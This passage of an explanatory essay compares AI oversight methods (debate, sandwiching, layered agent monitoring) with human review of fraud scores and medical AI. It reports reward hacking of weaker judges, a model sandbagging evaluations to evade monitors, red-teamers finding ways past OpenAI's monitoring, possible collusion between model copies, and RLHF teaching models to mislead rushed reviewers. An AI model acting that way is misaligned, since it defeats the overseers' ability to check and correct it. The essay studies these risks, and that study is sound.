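| 5 | 720–750 | 31 |
| 6 | 736–750 | 15 |
| 7 | 736–743 | 8 |
| 8 | 736–739 | 4 |
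| 9 | 738–739 | 2 |
| 10 | 738 | 1 |

Step 738 might be the statement that the function for paying interest takes the lock before it reads the balance. The engineer opens that function and sees that it reads the balance first. Another process could change the balance before the function takes the lock, and the interest payment would then overwrite that change. The opponent wins, and the engineer has found the bug by reading a few lines.

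If the argument had been sound, the opponent would still have had to choose a half each time. It would have ended up disputing a correct step, so the engineer would have ruled for the defender. An argument of a million steps would take only twenty rounds.

### What the judge has to assume

This procedure works only if honest arguments are easier to defend than dishonest ones. Irving and colleagues conjectured that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The halving example makes refuting a lie look easier than it is, because the opponent always knew which half to choose. A dishonest defender could write 1,000 plausible steps, knowing that one must be false but not which one. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the bad step. If it guesses, it will probably attack a correct step and lose.

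Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), who study when a debate that keeps splitting claims can remain sound despite this problem. In their protocol, prover-estimator debate, the prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then challenges estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on a smaller claim.

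If neither side knows which step is false, an honest estimator can doubt the conclusion without rejecting any particular step. It can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

However, the protocol's guarantee applies only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true is very unstable, since lowering each estimate by a tenth of a percentage point takes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. An honest prover would need a more stable argument, perhaps one with several independent reasons for the same conclusion, and nobody knows how many important questions have such an argument.

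The other assumption is that the judge can check the last step. The engineer can see whether a function takes a lock before it reads a balance, but might not be able to judge a claim about how a particular database handles locks when a server fails. More rounds don't help if the debate keeps ending at claims like that. Occasional random mistakes by the judge would do limited damage, because the developer could ask several judges. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because debaters can learn to steer the debate towards them. Voudouris and colleagues call this "judge hacking" and argue that it could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

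### Testing a method on non-experts

To test whether an oversight method helps people judge what they can't judge alone, researchers need someone who knows the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach that became known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model and the oversight method to produce or judge answers, without help from the experts. The experts then grade the results.

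The engineer's company could run such a test by giving ordinary programmers code changes whose faults its database specialists already know. If debating AIs helped the programmers come close to the specialists' results, that would be evidence for debate as a way to supervise AI. Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model at the task, so it can't directly test supervision of an AI that outperforms everyone.

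In an early test, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who questioned an unreliable language model answered more questions correctly than the people or the model did alone. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later traced part of the gain to knowledge the participants already had.

The first debate experiments used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) had better results with skilled human debaters: judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors in consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

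Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were 88% accurate with debates and 60% without them, while weaker models acting as judges were 76% accurate with debates and 48% without. Stronger advisers made judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate, as defenders of debate hope. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate still beat consultancy, but it consistently beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see.

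Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient substitute for a gap in ability, but it lets a debater settle the question by quoting a passage the judge can understand. A debater who is more capable than the judge may have no evidence as clear.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. Its adviser is wrong half the time, so deferring to it is a bad strategy, whereas reviewers usually supervise systems that are mostly right. Recchia and colleagues argue that a good method should do better than accepting the system's answer. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, and found no overall advantage for either of the two simple methods they tested, although showing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong.

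### Training against a weaker AI judge

For training, whether a judge stays reliable while a model practises against it matters more than whether it can get one answer right. A model that receives thousands of the judge's verdicts can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether debate prevents it. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

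In the ordinary setup, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate setup, the model also played a critic who tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the model received 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

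Without the critic, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions fell, and the judge became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With the critic, the judge's performance remained stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, since

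(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The improvement of two percentage points is small. The stability is more valuable, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Reward hacking began sooner with an even weaker judge, but letting the solver reply to the critic compensated for this.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults. They think that without some such restriction, exploiting the judge is probably the default result of training with debate.

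Other work from 2026 supports their caution. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and got more accurate solutions, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. One key difference from the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues note, is that the model could already solve most of its problems before training, which is probably why the team weakened it artificially. Elasky and colleagues studied debate without training and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic without that advantage can still persuade the judge but gives it little useful information.

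### People as judges

The DeepMind experiment had no human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most of the public knows little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about each subject. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

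Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debates clearly helped, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. The two groups also started at different levels of accuracy, so comparing their changes may exaggerate the advantage of debate.

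A developer could still use such judges. Across the main debate experiment and another in which people then discussed the debate in groups, judgements with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. But only about 28% of judgements were that confident. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. People gained nothing further from discussing the debate after reading it.

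The results with AI judges were less consistent than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models showed no significant change. They could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from debate than the human participants did. When the researchers instructed models to hold particular beliefs, half of which were false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. GPT-4o also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

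One finding counts against the idea that the truth is easier to defend. When panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a finished debate, judges in the minority who were right changed their minds more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, which supports using a varied jury. Because the judges changed their minds while talking to each other, the finding is evidence more about pressure to agree with a majority than about the debaters' arguments.

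### When the ability gap grows

An oversight method that works with a slightly stronger AI might fail with a much stronger one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied this by modelling oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. It used four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a game of hiding and finding a backdoor in code, and a wargame.

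Engels and colleagues measured ability in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. A 400-point lead means winning about ten contests for every one lost. They estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of this size if trusted models oversaw stronger ones, which could then become the trusted models for the next step. Their estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor game and 9.4% for the wargame. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest rate at a fixed gap, but that all four rates fell as the overseen system became stronger.

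These percentages depend on the models of the time and the design of each game, so they aren't forecasts for a real laboratory, but the direction of the results is harder to dismiss. Even the best of the four methods failed about half the time at this gap, which would be unacceptable if one missed deception could do serious damage. A developer could keep the gap small by using its strongest trusted model to oversee a successor that is only slightly better. This would limit how far capability could advance before someone had checked the new model well enough to trust it.

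### AI monitors and human responders at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a simpler arrangement than debate. In March 2026, an AI monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the agents' sessions after they ended, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. It checked the agents' written reasoning and tool use for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or company rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

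OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that had four automated layers by October. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes as it works. The next three are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Human responders can then intervene before an incident gets worse. The system monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

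This arrangement gives people questions they can answer. A responder who doesn't understand all the code an agent wrote can still tell whether the agent opened a file without permission. The engineer's bug would probably go undetected, since an honest mistake about locks isn't suspicious. A company would need a critic or a debate about the code itself to find it.

Layers of monitoring save human attention, but they can also hide failures. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 of a million sessions, and a case must pass through four layers before a person sees it. If each layer independently catches 90% of the misconduct that reaches it, people will see about 66 of the 100 cases (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Reviewing those cases more carefully won't reveal the other 34. To find them, someone has to examine sessions that the monitors cleared or stage misconduct to test the monitors. OpenAI lists audits of current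 traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among its checks.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in October 2026, describes a three-week test of the system as it stood in July. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they started.

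### Trusting the helper

If an engineer can't trust the agent that wrote the code, they have no obvious reason to trust the agent that reviews it. METR faced this problem in another investigation in 2026, into the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the investigators spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read this material and still doubted whether its answers were truthful.

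The helper doesn't need to be trustworthy when a person can check its work. If it gives the engineer a sequence of events that makes an update disappear, the engineer can run the sequence. METR's investigators could likewise open a transcript at the line an AI had cited. But the person still has to do the check, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often. People also can't check a citation that a dishonest helper leaves out.

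Debate is meant to solve the problem of omissions by giving a second system an incentive to point out what the first leaves out. The two systems don't have to be honest by nature, as long as training rewards each for winning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the same model played both solver and critic, and the critic still kept the judge reliable for longer. Training also raised the model's accuracy when the researchers prompted it to behave in misaligned ways, and the gain was larger with debate than without.

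That evidence is encouraging but limited. Misalignment caused by a prompt is fairly shallow, and a model that had acquired a hidden goal during training might be harder to correct. Two copies of it could also recognise that they share the goal and hold back criticism of each other, at least when it mattered to them. Even without colluding, they are likely to share blind spots. If neither copy knows how the database behaves when a server fails, the engineer won't learn about it from either of them.

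The developer can reduce both risks by choosing a different helper. An older model whose behaviour people have studied for longer may be less likely to collude, and a model from another company may make different mistakes. But the older model will usually be weaker, and Elasky and colleagues' result suggests that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Mistakes can also accumulate if each generation of models is used to check the next. If five successive checks each have an independent 90% chance of going well, the chance that all five go well is only 59%.

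The company could also measure the helper directly by planting faults that its specialists understand, asking the helper to review the code, and counting how many it reports. Green would require a similar test of a human reviewer. A good score would rule out incompetence on faults of that kind. It would be weaker evidence of honesty if the helper could tell which faults were planted, since it could report those and say nothing about others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. When testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught.

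## One problem or two

A fraud score can be wrong about a claimant, but the system that produces it can't detect a test and behave better until the test is over. An engineer who supervises a capable AI agent can't rule out that the agent will do this. That difference suggests that the engineer and a benefits officer who reviews fraud scores need separate research and remedies. Yet both have limited time and knowledge to decide whether to approve a machine's output.

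### The search for common ground

Between 2018 and 2021, several papers tried to reconcile researchers who studied AI's present harms with those who studied its future risks. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed reconciling them through their mutual interest in AI. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that the two sets of issues have many connections. It suggested that present-day policies, collaborations and research directions could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on present harms could benefit from the other group's forecasting. Its abstract doesn't list human oversight among the connections.

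Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused some of the conflict. The labels combined four separate choices: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, so a researcher can study the very long-term effects of today's algorithms, such as lasting inequality. Prunkl and Whittlestone don't discuss oversight either, but their argument applies well to it. In 2020, supervising AI that programs better than its overseer was a problem for the future. Engineers now do it every day, so their case and the benefits officer's no longer differ in timing.

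Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, looked for policies that both groups could support. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the deeper disagreement is hard to resolve. Their candidates were setting norms for publishing research that others could misuse, regulating military AI, and protecting public debate from disinformation and citizens from opaque systems that shape their behaviour. They made no claim about whether human review works or who should do it.

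The post *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* treats these weapons as an early test for the safety of artificial general intelligence, partly because unpredictability and loss of control are key issues in both. But technologies that pose the same danger may still need different remedies.

Stix and Maas also warned that people can agree on a principle so vague that it only hides their disagreement. "Effective human oversight" could easily become such a principle. Both fields might support a law that requires it, then disagree about Colorado's draft ban on automated help for reviewers, which makes more sense for a benefits officer than for an engineer supervising an AI that outperforms them.

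### The case for one problem

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) connect the two kinds of oversight. They write that accountability and scalable oversight "both grapple with reliable human supervision of complex systems". They make this point in passing and don't test it, but a simple decision rule makes it more precise.

Let p be the probability that the machine's output is right, given everything the reviewer has seen. Let A be the cost of accepting a wrong output and R the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting has an expected cost of pR, so the reviewer should accept when

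p > A / (A + R)

If wrongly stopping a claimant's payments does four times as much harm as missing a fraud, the officer should confirm a flag only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If shipping a faulty change is 19 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the engineer should approve a change only when it is more than 95% likely to be sound. The rule is the same for both, and neither reviewer can apply it well without a good estimate of that probability.

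Both kinds of reviewer are also tempted to approve the machine's output without checking it. If 98% of fraud flags are right, an officer who knows nothing else about a claim should confirm the flag, because 98% is above the threshold. Opening the file is worthwhile only because it might contain something that changes the answer, such as a payslip that dates the back pay. An engineer whose agent is right 97% of the time is in a similar position. As the machine gets more reliable, a typical check finds fewer errors, so a reviewer can stop looking without being lazy or biased.

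If this is the central difficulty, research on workload, training and how evidence is displayed should apply to both reviewers. Jain and colleagues similarly treat amplified oversight as a problem of human-computer interaction. An interface that prompts officers to open the right document might also be a useful model for one that gets engineers to open the right function.

But the rule doesn't specify who sets the costs, what makes an output right, or whether more time would improve the reviewer's estimate. It also treats the machine as fixed, although some machines learn from the reviewer's decisions.

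### Costs, answers and ability

The person harmed by a mistake may have no say in how the reviewer weighs it. When the officer confirms a wrong flag, the claimant loses the money, but the agency decides how careful its officers should be. An agency that counted only its own losses would set A close to zero and confirm almost every flag. An appeal is partly a way for claimants to make the agency take their losses seriously. The engineer's company shares more of its customers' interests, because it loses customers if its product loses their data. The overlap is smaller when the company builds AI that could harm people who never chose to use it.

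Roytburg and Miller draw this contrast more broadly. They say safety research treats alignment as a problem of control, whereas ethics research treats it as a problem of justice and asks whose interests a system serves. They consider the two complementary. That seems right, but the problems are still different, because a perfectly controlled fraud-detection system could enforce an unjust rule.

The decision rule also assumes that an output can be right or wrong regardless of how the reviewer reaches a verdict. That holds for the back pay, which the scheme's rules say isn't income. It holds less well for the lender that restarts its count of an applicant's years in a job after parental leave. No reviewer can look up whether that policy is fair, and people may accept the outcome mainly because someone heard both sides and gave reasons. A fair lottery is the extreme case, since the result is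 right only because the draw was fair.

A bug that loses customers' data is a bug no matter how anyone finds it, so alignment researchers can score reviewers against an answer key, as most debate experiments do. But many of the outputs alignment researchers care about, such as a chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma, have no answer key, and many institutional decisions do have a correct answer. Whether a case has a correct answer therefore varies within each field about as much as it does between the two fields.

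The difference between lacking time and lacking ability is also a matter of degree. The engineer might find the lost update in a month, but a company that can't spare the month has to treat the bug as beyond the engineer's ability.

### When the machine learns from its reviewer

The most important difference between the two kinds of oversight is whether the reviewer's verdicts change the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, developers build a reward model from people's ratings and train the language model to score well on it. This uses human approval as a proxy for correctness, so training can reward an output that only looks right.

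Suppose the engineer's agent submits 100 changes. Sixty are sound, 30 contain a fault that the engineer recognises, and ten contain the lost-update bug, which the engineer misses. The engineer rejects the 30 and approves the other 70. If training makes the agent produce each kind of change in proportion to the number the engineer approved, about 86 of the next 100 changes will be sound and 14 will have the bug.

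The agent has improved a great deal, but the engineer, who used to catch 30 of the 40 faulty changes, now catches none of the 14. The engineer is as skilled and works as hard as before, but their error-correction rate has fallen from 75% to zero because training has removed exactly the faults they could see.

The outcome is worse if the faulty code is also more appealing. Handling simultaneous updates properly takes extra code that can look odd. Suppose the engineer therefore approves only 90% of the sound changes but all of those with the bug. Each round of training then multiplies the ratio of buggy to sound changes by 1/0.9. After ten rounds, 32% of the changes have the bug, and after twenty, 58% do. The engineer still approves more than 90% of the work in every round after the first. Real training is less simple, but the example shows how approval can stay high while quality falls.

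Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in practice. They used two small models that are now several generations out of date, so their numbers don't measure current systems. In one task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

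For the reading task, the researchers trained the model using one of two reward models. The first was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the second on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the answer key, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers typically relied on two or three simple tests of their own. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, an average of 34.

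In all three versions, approval rose but correctness barely changed. The error-correction rates below cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Error-correction rate before training | Error-correction rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
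| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Wrong programs written before training usually failed the reviewer's first test, but some written afterwards passed every test the reviewer ran. They were also harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on those tests. In the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

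When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The reviewers also lacked time more than ability, since people without a time limit produced the answer key for the reading task. A machine can therefore learn to exploit reviewers who are rushed, even if they are capable of judging its work.

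### A dispute over the evidence

Later work has weakened the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The language model saw only the beginning, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When the language model usually can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, training can teach the language model little except how to sound convincing.

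They reran the version that used general chatbot preferences, giving the full passage to both models. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about half to just over 70%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the experiment with human reviewers. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they did not rerun it.

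In reply, Wen's team said they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. That is a fair reason to study such a judge, but withholding the passage makes the experiment poor evidence of how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead, and better evidence of what happens when the judge cannot check an answer.

An engineer who doesn't understand simultaneous updates is somewhat like a judge who hasn't read the passage, except that the agent can probably write the correct code, whereas Wen's model often couldn't have known the right answer. If the engineer approves correct code at least as often as faulty code, training may favour correct code even though the engineer can't tell the two apart.

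Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' approval has already led real products to mislead people. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises related evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Sharma and colleagues found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering to be reliable.

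A company can notice flattery and reverse the change that caused it, but it gets no such warning of a fault that reviewers systematically miss. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, they could tell that its accuracy was falling only because they had an answer key.

This makes planted errors a less reliable test of a reviewer. Specialists plant errors they already know about, whereas the faults that remain after training are the ones the reviewer failed to notice. An engineer might catch eight out of ten planted errors but very few of the agent's own. Automated detectors may have the same weakness. Wen and colleagues tested a probe of a model's internal activity that had worked almost perfectly on a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it, the probe did little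 better than guessing.

### Fixed scores and the people who run them

A fixed fraud score doesn't adapt to what officers overlook. If it flags back pay in January, it will still do so in June, and the officers can learn to look for it. An agency that measures how often its officers correct errors can rely on the result until the software, the claims or the working conditions change. The engineer's company would have to repeat its measurement after every round of training.

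The organisations that sell and use a fixed score can still adapt. A vendor that promised savings looks better when officers confirm more flags, and so does a manager whose budget depends on recovered money. Either could weaken the review without changing the score, by shortening the time allowed for each case, leaving the source of a payment off the screen or setting targets like those in the Robodebt scheme. If managers keep only the changes that raise the confirmation rate, the result may resemble training a model on approval.

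If an agency's targets discourage officers from overriding a score, somebody chose those targets, and a court or journalist can ask why. The law can also forbid the agency to penalise officers for overrides. Training, however, can produce a model that exploits a reviewer's blind spot without anyone at the company knowing that the blind spot exists, which makes this much harder to prohibit.

A score can also become adaptive. Suppose the vendor updates the software each year and counts every flag that an officer confirmed as a proven fraud. The claimant's back pay then enters the data as an example of fraud, and the next version will rate back pay as more likely to be fraudulent. Successful appeals would correct some of those examples if the agency sent the results back to the vendor. An appeal would then protect the claimant and also supply feedback that doesn't depend on the officer's judgement.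 Whether an organisation needs to guard against training on approval therefore depends on how it updates its system, not on which field studies it.

### How rarely the fields engage

Few researchers have compared the two kinds of oversight directly. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Co-authorship is only a rough sign of influence, since researchers can read work by people they have never worked with.

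In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, split almost equally between AI ethics and AI safety. They excluded 19 that had no full text online and rated the content of each of the others from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two. By this measure, 95.4% were disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 32 mainly attacked the other field, and only 59 engaged with the disagreements while working on shared problems, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging. Of these 59 papers, 38 came from safety and 21 from ethics.

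A language model, GPT-6 Luna, did the sorting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by rating 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figures are not an independent check. Only 100 of the papers they rated came from the disengaged group, which had more than 3,300, so the model could have missed some bridging work.

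The count of 59 is therefore uncertain, but such errors can't easily explain an overall imbalance this large. A paper on how models handle noisy data may have no reason to discuss benefit appeals, and this method would still label it disengaged, so the imbalance doesn't show that 95% of researchers are ignoring something they need.

The findings on particular topics are more relevant to oversight. Concern about a lack of recourse from automated decisions appeared almost exclusively in ethics papers, partly because those papers all came from two conferences where research on recourse often appears. On human-AI interaction, ethics papers more often examined harms that arise when people deal with AI systems, while safety papers concentrated on agents that act autonomously or interact with other agents.

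Papers that bridged the two fields mostly discussed values. About 31% of them dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with reward models, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each. The bridging papers typically applied a safety method such as reward modelling to an ethical question such as whose values a system should follow. Public oversight, meaning audits and incident reports, came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only one of the 21 from ethics.

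Since so little work addresses both kinds of oversight, most of the evidence must come from studies that each field designed for its own purposes. Answers to three factual questions would help settle how much the fields can learn from each other. The first is whether people defer to language models and AI agents the same way they defer to risk scores and older automation. The second is whether AI assistance helps reviewers catch more of a machine's errors or merely makes them more likely to agree with it. The third is whether the people affected by a decision notice errors that its official reviewers miss.

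## Whether reviewers defer to machines in the same way

A benefits officer who confirms a wrong fraud flag and an engineer who approves a model's faulty code have both deferred to a machine. Both mistakes appear in their employers' records as a person agreeing with a machine that was wrong. But the officer may never have opened the file, while the engineer may have read the code for an hour without finding the fault. Much of the research on automation bias concerns people who could have found the correct answer. If people who supervise capable models usually can't, that research may be a poor guide to what would help them.

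### Not looking and not being able to tell

An inattentive reviewer doesn't look at evidence that would have changed their verdict, or gives it little thought. More time may fix this, but not the problem of a reviewer who considers the evidence and still lacks the ability to tell a right output from a wrong one.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar whose participants drew a similar distinction. They concluded that effective oversight depends on epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. The engineer lacks epistemic access, being in no position to know whether the code is sound. An officer who skips the file lacks self-control or the right intentions, or works for an agency that allows no time to read it.

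Sometimes a reviewer can't tell that something is wrong because the screen doesn't show it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, points out that an agent can deliver a result that looks clean but has a defect no one can see at sign-off. An engineer who receives only a summary and a list of passed tests will not find the lost-update bug in them, however carefully they read.

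The two causes are also hard to tell apart when checking takes a lot of work. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. Employers may also discourage slow checks. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become "the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

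### Two rates instead of one

Overall accuracy hides deference, so it helps to split it in two. Let q₀ be the reviewer's accuracy on cases the machine gets wrong, which is the error-correction rate, and q₁ their accuracy on cases it gets right. If the machine is right on a share a of all cases, then

reviewer's overall accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

Suppose a machine is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer working alone is right on 90% of those 900 and on 40% of the other 100. When the same reviewer sees the machine's answer first, the rates become 98% and 15%.

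| | Right where the machine is right | Right where the machine is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Reviewer alone | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Reviewer who sees the machine's answer | 882 | 15 | 897 |

When the reviewer sees the machine's answer, they get 47 more cases right but correct only 15 of the machine's errors instead of 40. A manager who looked only at the totals would miss that drop and conclude that showing the answer helped. The pair also does slightly worse than the machine alone, because the reviewer overturns 18 right answers while correcting 15 wrong ones.

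A reviewer with the final say improves on the machine only if they correct more of its wrong answers than they overturn right ones, that is, if (1 − a)·q₀ is larger than a·(1 − q₁). This gets harder as machines improve. A reviewer who corrects 15% of this machine's errors must overturn less than about 1.7% of its right answers to improve on it. If the machine were right 99% of the time, the limit would be about 0.15%.

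The two rates also show what kind of change took place. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how readily they give one of the answers (their criterion). If every case has two possible answers, the reviewer working alone in effect rejects 40% of the machine's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Sensitivity is then

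d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.10) ≈ 1.03

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the reviewer who sees the answer first, it is z(0.15) − z(0.02) ≈ 1.02. So this reviewer can distinguish right from wrong about as well as before, but now needs much stronger grounds to disagree.

The overseers in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) were language models, not people. Across 4,551 judgements, long accounts of how a piece of work was done did not make them miss more errors, but did make some of them reject correct work. A single accuracy figure would not have revealed this shift in their criterion, the threshold for rejecting work.

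### What the clinical studies measured

Some of the clearest figures on both rates come from medicine. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the EDPS cited, 27 radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

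A gap that large strongly suggests deference, but without the same radiologists' unaided readings of those 12 images, we can't tell how much of the gap was due to over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it.

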